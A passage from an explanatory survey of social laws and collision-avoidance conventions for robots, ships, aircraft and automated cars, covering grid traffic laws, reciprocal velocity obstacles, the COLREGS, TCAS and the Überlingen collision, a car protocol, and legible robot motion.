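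**Lanes and cells.** Their second law is much faster but requires each robot to sense others at neighbouring points, including diagonal ones. It lays a coarse grid of main lanes over the fine one, dividing it into cells 2*m* points wide. A journey then goes as follows:

1. The robot travels along one-way lanes. Odd rows run right and even rows left, while odd columns run down and even columns up.
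2. At a junction of lanes, the first robot to arrive goes first, and ties go to the robot on a column.
3. The robot may change between rows and columns only *k* times, where *k* is a small constant, before it enters the cell that contains its destination.
4. Inside the cell, it drives along the lowest row until it reaches the far end, a point called *x*, or finds another robot in front of it. It stops there for 2*n* + *ckm* units of time, then continues to *x* if it has not already arrived.
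5. From *x*, it crosses to a fixed point *g* in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, by any route that stays off the paths reserved for arriving and leaving, and visits its destination on the way.
6. From *g*, it leaves the cell along a fixed path.

No two robots can collide while crossing a cell, because each takes exactly the same number of steps from *x* to *g*. The robot that set out earlier always has fewer steps left, and two robots with different numbers of steps left cannot be at the same point. To guarantee this, the law forbids many actions that would be harmless in a particular case. A robot may not go back one point along an empty lane, and it must wait the full time at *x* even if it is alone in the cell.

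If a robot alone on the grid could reach a destination in *t* units of time, under this law it can get there in *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*), provided that the number of robots is at most of the order of √*n*. The *o*(*n*) term becomes negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. The energy used on a long journey is only slightly more than *t*, because a robot can switch itself off while it waits.

The remainder can be significant at *n* = 100. With 10 robots, 4 permitted turns and 2 units per restart, the wait in step 4 is 200 + 80 = 280 units, and crossing the cell takes another 38. The 80 and the 38 both belong to the remainder. Together they can add 118 units, more than *n* itself, before any delay at junctions. With 100 robots on a grid 10,000 points wide, the same two items come to about 12% of *n*.

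A later law in the paper, Traffic Law 5, treats the whole grid as one cell. It works for any number of robots below *n*, which need no sensors and never stop. They start on the bottom row and drive to a point *x* next to its right-hand end. From there, each takes any shortest route to the top left corner, moving only up and left and staying off the top row until the end. It then follows the top row to the right, comes down the right-hand column and returns to *x*. As in the cells, robots that left *x* at different times always have different distances left to travel. A lap takes 4*n* − 4 steps, and Shoham and Tennenholtz state that a robot can achieve each goal within 4*n* steps.

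That bound seems to be measured from *x*. If a robot has just moved one column to the left when it learns that its destination is near the top of the column it left, it cannot turn back. It has to finish the lap first, and at *n* = 100 it will arrive after nearly 500 steps.

For a destination that a lone robot could reach in 100 steps on a 100 by 100 grid, the three laws compare like this:

| Law | Sensing | Number of robots | Guarantee | Time at *n* = 100, *t* = 100 |
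|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | None | Fewer than *n* (99) | Order of *n*² | Up to 9,999 |
| Lanes and cells | Neighbouring points | Order of √*n* (about 10) | *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*) | 300 plus the remainder |
| Laps | None | Fewer than *n* (99) | 4*n* | Up to 396, counting from *x* |

Even with no sensors and ten times as many robots, the lap law is about as fast here as lanes and cells once the remainder is included. The same holds for other values of *n*, because the longest journey on the grid takes a lone robot just under 2*n* steps, and lanes and cells also guarantee only about 4*n* steps for that journey. Lanes and cells are faster on shorter journeys and use much less energy, since a robot doing laps uses energy on every step. They also leave more room for planning, because a robot doing laps can visit several destinations in one lap only if it can reach them in order without turning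 back. Otherwise it has to go round again.

If the robots can restart quickly, the designer can shorten journeys further. With *c* = 1.5, Shoham and Tennenholtz drop the long wait from the law for lanes and cells, and a journey of 100 steps takes about 150 units of time. They conclude that robots that accelerate quickly and cheaply may be a better investment than a sophisticated communication system.

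### Choosing among useful laws

All three grid laws are useful in the formal sense, so a designer needs another criterion to choose between them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz introduced one, minimality, in *Minimal Social Laws* (1998). A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Minimality is attractive because agents with more lawful actions can cope better when their goals or abilities change.

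Their main example has robots moving between stations around a ring. Each robot can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay put, and can see two stations in each direction. One useful law makes every robot move clockwise all the time. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz replace it with two prohibitions:

- a robot may not stay put if the station immediately behind it, in the anticlockwise direction, is occupied;
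- a robot may not step anticlockwise unless the two stations behind it are both free.

If one robot is directly behind another, the one in front may not stay or back up, so it has to move forward and the one behind is free to follow. If one empty station separates them, the one in front may stay but may not back into the gap. These rules prevent every collision, and a robot can still reach any station by going clockwise. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that the law is minimal.

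But minimality measures how much a law prohibits, not how predictable it makes the robots. When every robot moves clockwise, anyone can predict exactly where a given robot will be in ten steps. Under the minimal law, a robot with no others nearby could be at any of 21 stations by then. That is fine for robots that only need to avoid their immediate neighbours, but bad for a robot arm that has to meet one at a particular station.

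Relaxing a law can also disrupt the plans of agents who relied on it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe two agents who each choose between *a* and *b*, where the only bad combination is *b* by the first agent with *a* by the second. Even without a law, the first agent can play *a* and the second can play *b*, and each is safe whatever the other does. The minimal law therefore forbids nothing. But if an earlier law restricted the first agent to *a*, the second may have got used to playing *a* too, and lifting the restriction would allow the bad combination. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore define another standard, which lets a designer relax a law only if every plan that worked before still works.

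Deciding whether a designer can safely lift a single prohibition is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. But there is a quick method when each agent's goal is to follow a fixed plan. A program goes through one agent's plan step by step, forbids the other agent any action that would disrupt that plan, and permits everything else. It then repeats the process with the agents reversed.

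A designer may instead want a law that agents with limited abilities can follow. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call one law simpler than another if it requires agents to distinguish fewer situations. Their example is overtaking on a two-lane country road. A rule that permits overtaking when nothing is coming requires drivers to see far ahead, which they can't do reliably at night with poor headlamps. A complete ban is more restrictive but works for drivers who can't see far. Simplicity and minimality often conflict, although Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that one efficient law for the robot grid is both simple and minimal.

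When people or machines already have settled habits, it also matters how much a new law would disrupt them. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge suggest choosing the law that achieves its objective with the least change from the status quo, because they expect people to accept it more readily. They consider several ways of measuring change. The obvious measure, counting the transitions that the law forbids, can mislead. In their example, an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to one of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. A ban on lending it directly to one particular teacher counts as a change, even though every property of interest, such as whether a teacher has the laptop, stays the same.

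They therefore also measure change by the valued features that a law destroys, ranked by importance. Suppose the objective is to ensure that the director never has a choice about what to do next with the laptop. One law could require the director to keep it, and another could require the director to return it to the administrator immediately. Each law removes one option, but under the first law the administrator may never get the laptop back. If its return is the most important feature, the conservative choice is the second law.

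*Optimal Social Laws* (Ågotnes and Wooldridge, 2010) weighs a law's benefits against its drawbacks. It looks for the best balance using integer programming, a standard technique for problems made up of whole-number or yes-or-no decisions. A designer can then reject a law that would achieve its aim if its drawbacks are too great.

### Laws that agents would choose to obey

All these criteria assume that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, considers agents that are built by competing designers and will break a law if they gain by it. He assumes that the agents are cautious, like the driver who pulled onto the verge, and judge each action by its worst outcome. A law is stable if all the permitted actions guarantee an agent the same minimum payoff and no forbidden action would guarantee it more while the other agent obeys.

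Laws can be more stable when they leave agents some choice. Tennenholtz imagines two investors who can each choose among options A, B, C and D. With illustrative payoffs added to his example, each earns 1 if both stick to A and B. An investor who switches to D earns 2 if the other has chosen A but nothing if the other has chosen B, and for C these payoffs are reversed. If the law tells both to choose A, each knows what the other will do and has a reason to switch to D. Any other pair of fixed instructions that pays both of them 1 also gives each a reason to switch. If the law only forbids C and D, neither investor knows whether the other will pick A or B. Choosing C or D then risks earning nothing, so a cautious investor keeps the certain 1.

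Investors keep to this law because each is slightly unpredictable, unlike drivers, who keep right because they can predict each other. The result also depends heavily on the investors being cautious. An investor who maximized average earnings, and thought the other even slightly more likely to choose A than B, would switch to D.

Tennenholtz shows that some games have no stable law. Deciding whether a given game has one is NP-complete, though it becomes tractable when one agent has far fewer options than the other. Stability does not address agents that break a law through malfunction or malice.

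### Getting a program to check or find the law

Wooldridge (2004) showed in *Social Laws in Alternating Time* that designers can check a proposed social law with existing model checkers, which are programs that test whether a system satisfies a formal statement. The statements are written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which expresses claims of the form "these agents can ensure this, whatever the others do". Ågotnes and colleagues use a related logic and note that the time needed to check whether a law achieves its objective grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

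Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, let any ATL statement serve as the condition for permitting an action. A rule could then allow a robot to enter an aisle only if it will still be able to get out whatever the other robots do. They prove that finding such laws is still NP-complete, even when the designer wants several at once, so allowing subtler laws does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. The main step was to show that a suitable law never has to be impractically long, because a reasonably short statement can always distinguish any two situations that differ in a way that matters.

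In their system, a law stops applying to an agent in any state where it would forbid everything the agent could do. The law therefore never leaves an agent without a lawful action, but the other agents cannot use it to predict what that agent will do in such a state.

These results measure difficulty against the number of states in the model, which can be enormous. Ten robots on a 100 by 100 grid have 10⁴⁰ possible arrangements, so even a polynomial-time method is impractical if it has to list them all. Karpas, Nir, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz have therefore worked on checking and finding social laws in planning languages. These languages avoid listing every state by describing each action in terms of what must be true beforehand and what it changes.

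Another approach is to exploit the shape of the space. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz report that Ben-Yitzhak and Tennenholtz developed a method for producing a traffic law for any grid, with or without obstacles, by deciding whether robots may use each segment, in which direction and at what speed. They also describe Onn and Tennenholtz's result that a program can quickly construct a useful law for any network of paths that stays connected when any single junction is closed. A warehouse with a dead-end aisle fails this condition because closing the aisle's entrance cuts off everything inside, and a robot leaving the aisle may meet another on its way in.

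## Which side to pass and who gives way

Two robots that meet in open space have room to pass, but they still need to agree on how. Either both must keep to the same side, such as their own right, or one must let the other go first. On roads, lanes settle most of this in advance. Ships, aircraft and many mobile robots spend much of their time outside lanes, so they need rules for what to do when they meet.

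### Two robots that swerve together

A robot moving among others often steers using a velocity obstacle. For robot A, this is the set of all velocities that would eventually make it collide with robot B if B kept its current velocity. On a chart of possible velocities, the set forms a cone with its tip at B's velocity. A chooses a velocity outside the cone, preferably one that points towards its goal, and repeats the calculation at short intervals.

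This works well when B doesn't react to A, like a trolley rolling across the floor. It works less well when B runs the same program, as van den Berg, Lin and Manocha showed in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*. Suppose A and B are round robots, each 1 metre across, that start 10 metres apart and approach almost head-on, each travelling at 1 m/s. Each can clear the other most easily by moving to its own right, and would need a sideways speed of about 0.2 m/s if the other kept straight on, so both swerve right at that speed. When they recalculate, A finds that B is already moving aside fast enough for both of them, so A turns back towards its goal. B does the same at the same moment, which puts them back on a collision course, and they swerve again. They keep weaving as they approach, even though they picked the same side from the start.

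The robots can fix this by each doing half of the avoiding. A takes the average of its current velocity and one that lies outside the cone, which in the example means moving aside at 0.1 m/s. B does the same, and together they produce the 0.2 m/s they need. Neither can then return to its original course, because the other's 0.1 m/s is not enough to avoid a collision. On the chart, the cone keeps its shape but its tip moves to the average of the two robots' velocities, and this shifted cone is called the reciprocal velocity obstacle.

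Van den Berg and colleagues prove three things about a pair of robots that use it:

- they will not collide if both choose velocities outside the shifted cone and pass on the same side;
- they will pass on the same side if each chooses the permitted velocity closest to its current one;
- choosing that closest velocity also prevents the weaving.

The same-side result follows from symmetry. If the smallest change of velocity that lets A avoid a collision is *u*, then B's is −*u*, so two robots facing each other both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. Van den Berg and colleagues also ran simulations with hundreds of agents in dense groups, but the proofs cover only two agents.

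Those proofs assume that each robot chooses the velocity closest to its current one. A robot heading for a goal usually chooses the velocity closest to the one that leads there, which may be different. A third robot may also block the smallest swerve. As Snape, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, A may then go right while B goes left, and the two get stuck in a "reciprocal dance", like two walkers who keep blocking each other's way. Walkers soon break the pattern by chance, but robots running the same program can repeat the same correction, and Snape and colleagues describe an arrangement in which they would do so forever.

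### Making one side the harder one

The hybrid version reduces the dancing by making it harder to pass on one side. The program checks which side of the cone's centre line A's current velocity lies on. If it lies to the right, then by symmetry B's velocity lies to the right of its own centre line, so both robots get the same answer without communicating. In that case, a robot still has to do half the avoiding if it passes on the right, but has to do all of it if it tries to pass on the left. In the example, it could go right at 0.1 m/s but would have to go left at 0.2 m/s.

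Snape and colleagues tested this on iRobot Create machines, small disc-shaped robots that they tracked with an overhead camera, and reported that the robots took direct routes without colliding or oscillating. They say that robots using the method can still try to pass on the wrong side, although they tend not to persist. When a robot in a crowd finds no permitted velocity, it drops the most distant robot from the calculation and tries again. This occasionally led to collisions or deadlocks in simulations with several hundred agents.

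Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), also by van den Berg and colleagues, excludes the wrong side altogether. For each neighbour, a robot works out the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time, and takes on half of it. This divides the robot's possible velocities with a straight line, and the robot may choose only from one side. With several neighbours, it must stay on the permitted side of every line. It then takes the permitted velocity nearest to its preferred one, which a computer can find very quickly. *Independent Navigation of Multiple Robots and Virtual Agents* (Snape, Guy and colleagues, 2010) used ORCA to steer groups of robots.

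ORCA rules out collisions within the set time as long as every robot can find a permitted velocity. In a dense crowd, there may be no permitted velocity, and the robot then takes the one that breaks the limits by the least. ORCA also has no proof of liveness, the guarantee that every agent eventually reaches its goal. Two robots that meet in a doorway can each stop to avoid the other.

In all these methods, the robots choose a side at each encounter from their positions and velocities. This is efficient, but it gives an onlooker little basis for predicting the side before the encounter begins. It also seems fragile when the approach is almost perfectly head-on, since a small measurement error could then lead the two robots to choose different sides. "Always keep right" avoids both problems but makes some detours longer. Suppose two robots need 1 metre between their centres to pass and are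 already on course to pass 0.8 metres apart on the left. They need only another 0.2 metres of clearance on that side, but a strict keep-right rule would make them cross over, which takes a combined sideways shift of 1.8 metres.

### A roundabout that forms anywhere

Aircraft have a harder problem than robots because they cannot stop. Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues, in *Decentralized cooperative policy for conflict resolution in multi-vehicle systems*, designed a rule for vehicles that move at constant speed and can only turn so tightly. Each vehicle reserves the disc that it would cover by turning right as tightly as it can, plus a safety margin. No vehicle may let its disc overlap another's. The vehicle then does one of four things:

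1. If its disc has a clear way to the goal, it circles to the right until it points in the correct direction, then goes straight and takes the disc with it.
2. If another disc is in the way, it turns gently left, so that its own disc rolls anticlockwise around the edge of the other. Cars go round a roundabout in this direction in countries that drive on the right.
3. If the other disc moves off while it is rolling, it turns left as sharply as it can, where the other discs allow, to regain contact.
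4. If it can do none of these, it holds, circling to the right inside its disc, which stays where it is.

Reserving a whole disc for each vehicle forbids many harmless moves. A vehicle occupies only one edge of its disc at any moment, and another could often cut across the far side without coming near it. But the reservation ensures that every vehicle can stop its disc at any instant by turning right, even though the vehicle itself cannot stop. Pallottino and colleagues prove that if no discs overlap at the start, none ever will, so collisions are impossible for any number of vehicles. A vehicle needs to know only the positions and headings of its near neighbours, not their destinations. At most six discs can touch its own, so the calculation stays small however many vehicles there are.

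Liveness was much harder to establish. Vehicles can get into a livelock, in which they keep moving but never arrive. Suppose five vehicles have destinations close together, and their discs form a ring around those destinations. The vehicles all hold, then all start to roll, lose contact, turn to regain it, and end up in the same ring, each moved round by one place. Pallottino and colleagues prove that some starting arrangement leads to a livelock whenever the destinations are crowded beyond a defined limit. They also tried to prove the converse, that well-spaced destinations always prevent livelock, but succeeded only for two vehicles.

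The researchers tested the rule for ten vehicles by running 27,000 simulations with random starts and well-spaced destinations, and every vehicle arrived in all of them. They conclude with 99% confidence that the rule fails in less than 1% of such cases. This is cautious, since even a true failure rate of 0.02% would give less than a 1% chance of 27,000 straight successes. However, the known livelocks depend on precise, symmetrical arrangements, which random sampling rarely produces. In more than 20,000 further runs, the destinations were too close together, and every vehicle still reached its goal in 96.4% of them.

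This safety delayed the vehicles. On average, the last of the ten arrived 80% later than it would have if they had all ignored one another, even though their discs covered only 7% of the space. *Using minimal communication to improve decentralized conflict resolution for non-holonomic vehicles* later added a small amount of communication to the rule to improve speed and liveness.

### Holding course at sea

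Robots can also share the work of avoiding a collision unequally. Van den Berg and colleagues allow one robot to do, say, 90% of the work while the other does 10%. In the extreme case, one robot does all of it and the other continues as if alone. This is precedence, a rule that settles which of two agents in conflict goes first. Ships have used it for well over a century.

The *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (COLREGS) sets these rules for ships, and the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv reproduces the text. Ships that meet head-on each turn to starboard, the ship's right-hand side when facing forward. Ships in a narrow channel keep to its starboard side. When two ships under power cross, one is the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other is the stand-on vessel, which must hold its course and speed.

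Consider ship A heading north and ship B heading west. Each is 3 kilometres from the point where their paths cross, and each is doing 5 m/s, or about 10 knots. If neither does anything, they will meet there in ten minutes. Suppose each can hold its course or turn 30 degrees to either side. If we ignore the time it takes to turn, the closest they come to each other is as follows:

| | B holds course | B turns to port (left) | B turns to starboard (right) |
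|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds course** | 0 km | 1.1 km | 1.1 km |
| **A turns to port** | 1.1 km | 2.1 km | 0 km |
| **A turns to starboard** | 1.1 km | 0 km | 2.1 km |

Each turn gives a comfortable margin if the other ship holds its course. But when A turns to starboard and B turns to port, the turns cancel out and the ships meet after little more than seven minutes, sooner than if both had held course. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that the rule exists because the give-way vessel can easily avoid a ship that holds its course, but the two could collide if both change course.

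The regulations take the two ships through the encounter in stages:

1. **Recognising the risk.** Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. From A, ship B stays to the north-east the whole time. If there is any doubt, each ship must assume that the risk exists.
2. **Assigning the roles.** Under Rule 15, the ship with the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead of the other. OpenJurist's *33 USC 2015* has the same wording in the American rules for inland waters. B is on A's starboard side, so A must give way. The advice against crossing ahead removes the row of the table in which A turns to port.
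3. **A gives way.** Rule 16 requires A to act early and substantially, and Rule 8 requires a change large enough for the other ship to notice easily. With a turn of 5 degrees, A would miss B by about 185 metres, but B's crew might not see that it had turned at all. With a turn of 30 degrees, the crew can see A's new heading and know that it will pass behind them.
4. **B stands on.** Rule 17 confines B to the column in which it holds its course. International rules already required this of speed as well as course in 1897.
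5. **B may act.** As North of England P&I Association's *Rule 17* (2016), a marine insurer's guide, sets out, B may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that A is not taking appropriate action.
6. **B must act.** Once the ships are so close that A can no longer prevent a collision alone, B has to do whatever will best help to avoid one. If A needs 600 metres to turn clear, for example, this point comes two minutes before they would meet.

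FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* also states that a ship under power in B's position that acts early should, if circumstances allow, not turn to port for a vessel on its own port side. B cannot tell whether A will do nothing or belatedly make its proper turn to starboard. The table shows that a turn to port works in the first case but causes a collision in the second, while a turn to starboard is safe in both. All the distances in the table shrink in proportion if the ships act later, so B has less margin the longer it waits.

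A must still give way even after B has started to manoeuvre. B's priority is more limited than the phrase "right of way" suggests, because B must be predictable and has no licence to press on. Practical Boat Owner points out that the regulations give no vessel right of way over another. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treats cars with priority similarly.

The arrangement is weakest when B switches from standing on to acting, because Rule 17 gives no distance or time at which A's failure to give way becomes apparent. If B's officer loses patience just as A's officer finally reacts, each is again guessing what the other will do, and only the rule against turning to port still coordinates them. Rule 2 also permits departures from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

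### Ships without a crew

A programmer who wants software to obey these rules has to turn phrases such as "in ample time" into numbers. Researchers mostly test the resulting software in simulation, often on the 22 Imazu problems, named after the Japanese researcher who devised them, in which a ship meets one, two or three others. The tests typically record how close the ships came, and some also score whether the ship gave way when it should have, turned in the expected direction and acted early enough. These scores depend on the tester's thresholds, because the regulations don't specify any.

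Encounters with several ships are the hardest to score. Rules 15 and 17 concern two vessels at a time. A ship may be required to give way to a vessel on its starboard side and hold its course for another on its port side, and it can't do both. A human officer would fall back on the general duty of good seamanship, but for a test, someone must decide beforehand what counts as correct.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the Code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. It covers cargo ships, with a threshold of 500 gross tonnage according to the U.S. Coast Guard. The code sets goals, such as being as safe as a conventional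 ship, and lets designers decide how to meet them. Every ship must still have a master, who has overall responsibility but may be ashore.

IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary code, starting with a framework that its safety committee is due to consider in December 2026. It expects to work on the mandatory text in 2028, adopt the mandatory code by July 2030, and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) suggested instead that the code could become mandatory as early as 2028.

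The code refers autonomous ships to the COLREGS instead of giving them their own collision rules, according to The Maritime Executive's report on a draft from February 2026. This is sensible if the aim is predictability, because the crew of an approaching ship may not know whether anyone is on the other bridge. But the COLREGS rely partly on sound signals. In a narrow channel, a ship that can overtake only if the ship ahead makes room has to sound a signal, and the ship ahead sounds a different signal if it agrees. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or radio calls, and the draft did not require them to. A human crew that signals to such a ship may get no answer, and cannot tell whether the ship has refused or did not pick up the signal.

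### Up or down

Airliners coordinate by exchanging messages. Controllers and rules about cruising altitude normally keep them well apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the backup if those fail. The TCAS unit on each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. It first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

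An aircraft can usually avoid another by either climbing or descending, provided that the other goes the opposite way. When one unit chooses a climb for its own aircraft, it sends the other unit a message not to pass above it, and the other unit then has to choose a descent. If both units choose the same direction before either message arrives, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice. The numbers don't depend on which aircraft is better placed to climb. They only have to be different, so that the two units can't both reverse.

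ACAS X, the successor to TCAS sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, keeps this way of coordinating, so aircraft that use it can coordinate with those that still use TCAS. TCAS selects its advice using rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, the designers computed the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance, using a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, with penalties for collisions, needless alerts and changes of advice. Each unit looks up its current situation in the resulting table.

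The messages coordinate the two units' instructions, but the pilots still have to carry them out. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed near Überlingen. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working two positions alone, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance, and he noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the aircraft collided, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, the two TCAS units gave coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

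The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already started descending and continued to follow the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about their TCAS advisory. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS had chosen opposite directions, just as its designers intended. The controller's plan would have worked too, since the Tupolev would have passed below a Boeing that stayed level. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. Here is what each combination would have led to:

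| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Separation | Separation |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Separation |

German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had incomplete and partly contradictory instructions on what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. A similar conflict had already nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when a controller mistakenly told one of two Japan Airlines jets to descend. Its crew complied, although their TCAS instruction was to climb and the other jet was descending on TCAS instructions.

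International rules now state explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. A later version of the software is also better at detecting when an aircraft is not following its instructions, and at reversing the other aircraft's instructions when that would help. The rule change seems more basic because it adds a convention for choosing between conflicting instructions. Without one, a second source of good advice can make a collision more likely.

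### A protocol for cars

Cars that can exchange messages could negotiate in a similar way, but they have many more neighbours than an airliner does and need to settle who goes first over and over again. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, designed a protocol for this, adapting a method that computer scientists use when several programs compete for shared resources. The cars move over a grid of squares in discrete time steps. At each step, a car can speed up, slow down, go straight, turn or change lane, and the decisions go as follows:

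1. **Intended action.** The car ranks its possible actions against ten rules arranged in order of importance, and picks the best as the action it intends to take.
2. **Precedence.** Among cars travelling in the same direction on the same road, a car further ahead has precedence over those behind. Cars that are level with each other have equal precedence. No order applies between cars on different roads or in opposite directions, which meet only where traffic lights control them.
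3. **Conflict requests.** Two intended actions conflict if the cars would overlap, or if the car behind would no longer be able to brake safely. A car that wants to change lane then sends a request to the car it conflicts with, as long as that car is level or further back.
4. **Tokens.** A car gains one token for every step in which it fails to make progress and goes back to zero when it does. The car with the most tokens among those in conflict wins, and identification numbers break ties.
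5. **Final action.** The winner may change lane if doing so is safe. A car that received a request and lost has to brake as hard as it can. Any other car that can't take its intended action chooses the best way of going straight ahead, or brakes.

Every car always has the right to brake as hard as possible until it stops, and no other car may do anything that would make this unsafe. In the simulations, cars had a top speed of 3 squares per step and could reduce their speed by 1 each step. A car braking from top speed moves 2 squares, then 1, then stands still, so it needs room for those 3 squares. If moving over would leave another car too little room to stop even with its hardest braking, the first car must wait and may not even send a request, however many tokens it has.

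The protocol forbids some lane changes that would not cause a collision. For example, a driver might squeeze into a gap too short for the car behind to stop in, without causing a collision as long as nobody braked. But the car behind could then no longer rely on its reserved plan, and neither could anyone relying on that car.

#### Why the protocol is always safe

The proof is by induction, like the one for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If every car can brake safely to a stop at the start of one step, every car can do so at the start of the next, because the protocol permits only actions that cause no collision and preserve this ability. The argument holds at any traffic density because braking remains available. Cai and colleagues point out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not guarantee that the cars will make progress.

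The guarantees rest on a long list of assumptions:

- all cars follow the protocol and have the same abilities, and they move exactly as the model says;
- each car knows the positions, intentions and token counts of the others within the area that matters to it, and no message goes wrong;
- every car starts on its own square with a safe braking plan;
- traffic lights govern every intersection, every car knows what they show, and cars that obey them cannot collide there;
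- each red light lasts long enough for waiting cars to change lane, but not forever;
- roads have at most two lanes in each direction and no obstacles on them;
- a car treats its own destination as a fixed obstacle.

The model also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. They list imperfect sensors as another unsolved problem. Ordinary streets break several of these conditions at once, so the proof is better evidence that a shared protocol can work than that this one is ready for traffic.

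#### Why it can still seize up

Tokens are meant to provide liveness. A car that keeps losing collects more tokens until it outbids its neighbours, so no car should have to wait forever for a lane change. But tokens only decide who may use an empty square. If cars fill every square of the road around a city block and all try to continue around it, each car waits for the one ahead and none can move, even though every car has a safe braking plan.

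Cai and colleagues therefore prove liveness only for sparse traffic. The whole road network must have fewer than *M* − 1 cars, where *M* is the number of squares in its smallest loop, not counting intersections. If the smallest loop has 40 squares, the proof allows at most 38 cars, whether the network is a single block or an entire city. The limit is conservative, as they acknowledge, because it has to cover the worst case, in which all the cars end up on the same small loop.

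The simulations suggest that the danger is much rarer than the limit implies. Cai and colleagues ran 100 trials of 250 steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the proof allows, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations in time on a straight road, 36% on a grid of small blocks and 43% on a grid of large ones. New cars kept entering during the trials, so many of those that didn't arrive may have started too late, and the percentages don't show how much the protocol slowed cars down. In a 2021 poster, Cai and colleagues add that the protocol also helps after a crash, because a car is always entitled to brake and investigators can therefore look for the car that made braking unsafe.

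## Making predictability part of an agent's own objective

Every rule described so far forbids some actions outright. Designers can instead allow those actions but penalize them. A robot's planner already adds up penalties for time, distance or jerky movement and looks for the plan with the lowest total. If it also penalizes actions that others would not expect, the robot will skip an unexpected shortcut that saves one second but take one that saves a minute. The designer then has to estimate what others expect and decide how large the penalty for surprising them should be.

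### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that predictability and legibility can conflict. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

A robot hand has two bottles 40 centimetres ahead of it, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right, and is reaching for the one on the right. The predictable movement is a straight line, but a reach for the left bottle could reasonably start the same way. The legible movement swings out to the right first, which shows the target to an observer who doesn't know it but looks odd to one who does.

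Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for the newcomer's guess. They assume that people expect efficient movement, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, the probability of goal *G* is proportional to

exp(*V*(start, *G*) − *V*(now, *G*))

where *V* is the cost of the cheapest path to *G* from the place named. The formula favours goals that the movement so far has brought closer. Suppose 5 centimetres of path count as one unit of cost. When the hand is halfway along the straight line, the right bottle is 20.6 centimetres away and the left one 25, so an observer should be about 71% sure that the hand is going right. If the hand has instead swung out until it is directly in front of the right bottle, the distances are 20 and 28.3 centimetres,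 and the observer should be 84% sure. The detour adds only about a centimetre.

In an online study with 432 participants, Dragan and Srinivasa compared direct and exaggerated reaches by a dot, the two-armed robot HERB and a human. People guessed the goal sooner and more accurately from the exaggerated reaches, and on average rated the direct ones closer to what they had expected. Both effects were small. For HERB, the direct reach was no more expected than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a problem for any method that penalises surprises, because the designer may be wrong about what surprises people.

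Too much exaggeration can also make a robot's goal less clear. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) capped how far a legible path may depart from the efficient one, because a planner that maximises legibility alone can keep bending the path further. In the 2014 paper, people who watched the first half of a wildly exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object.

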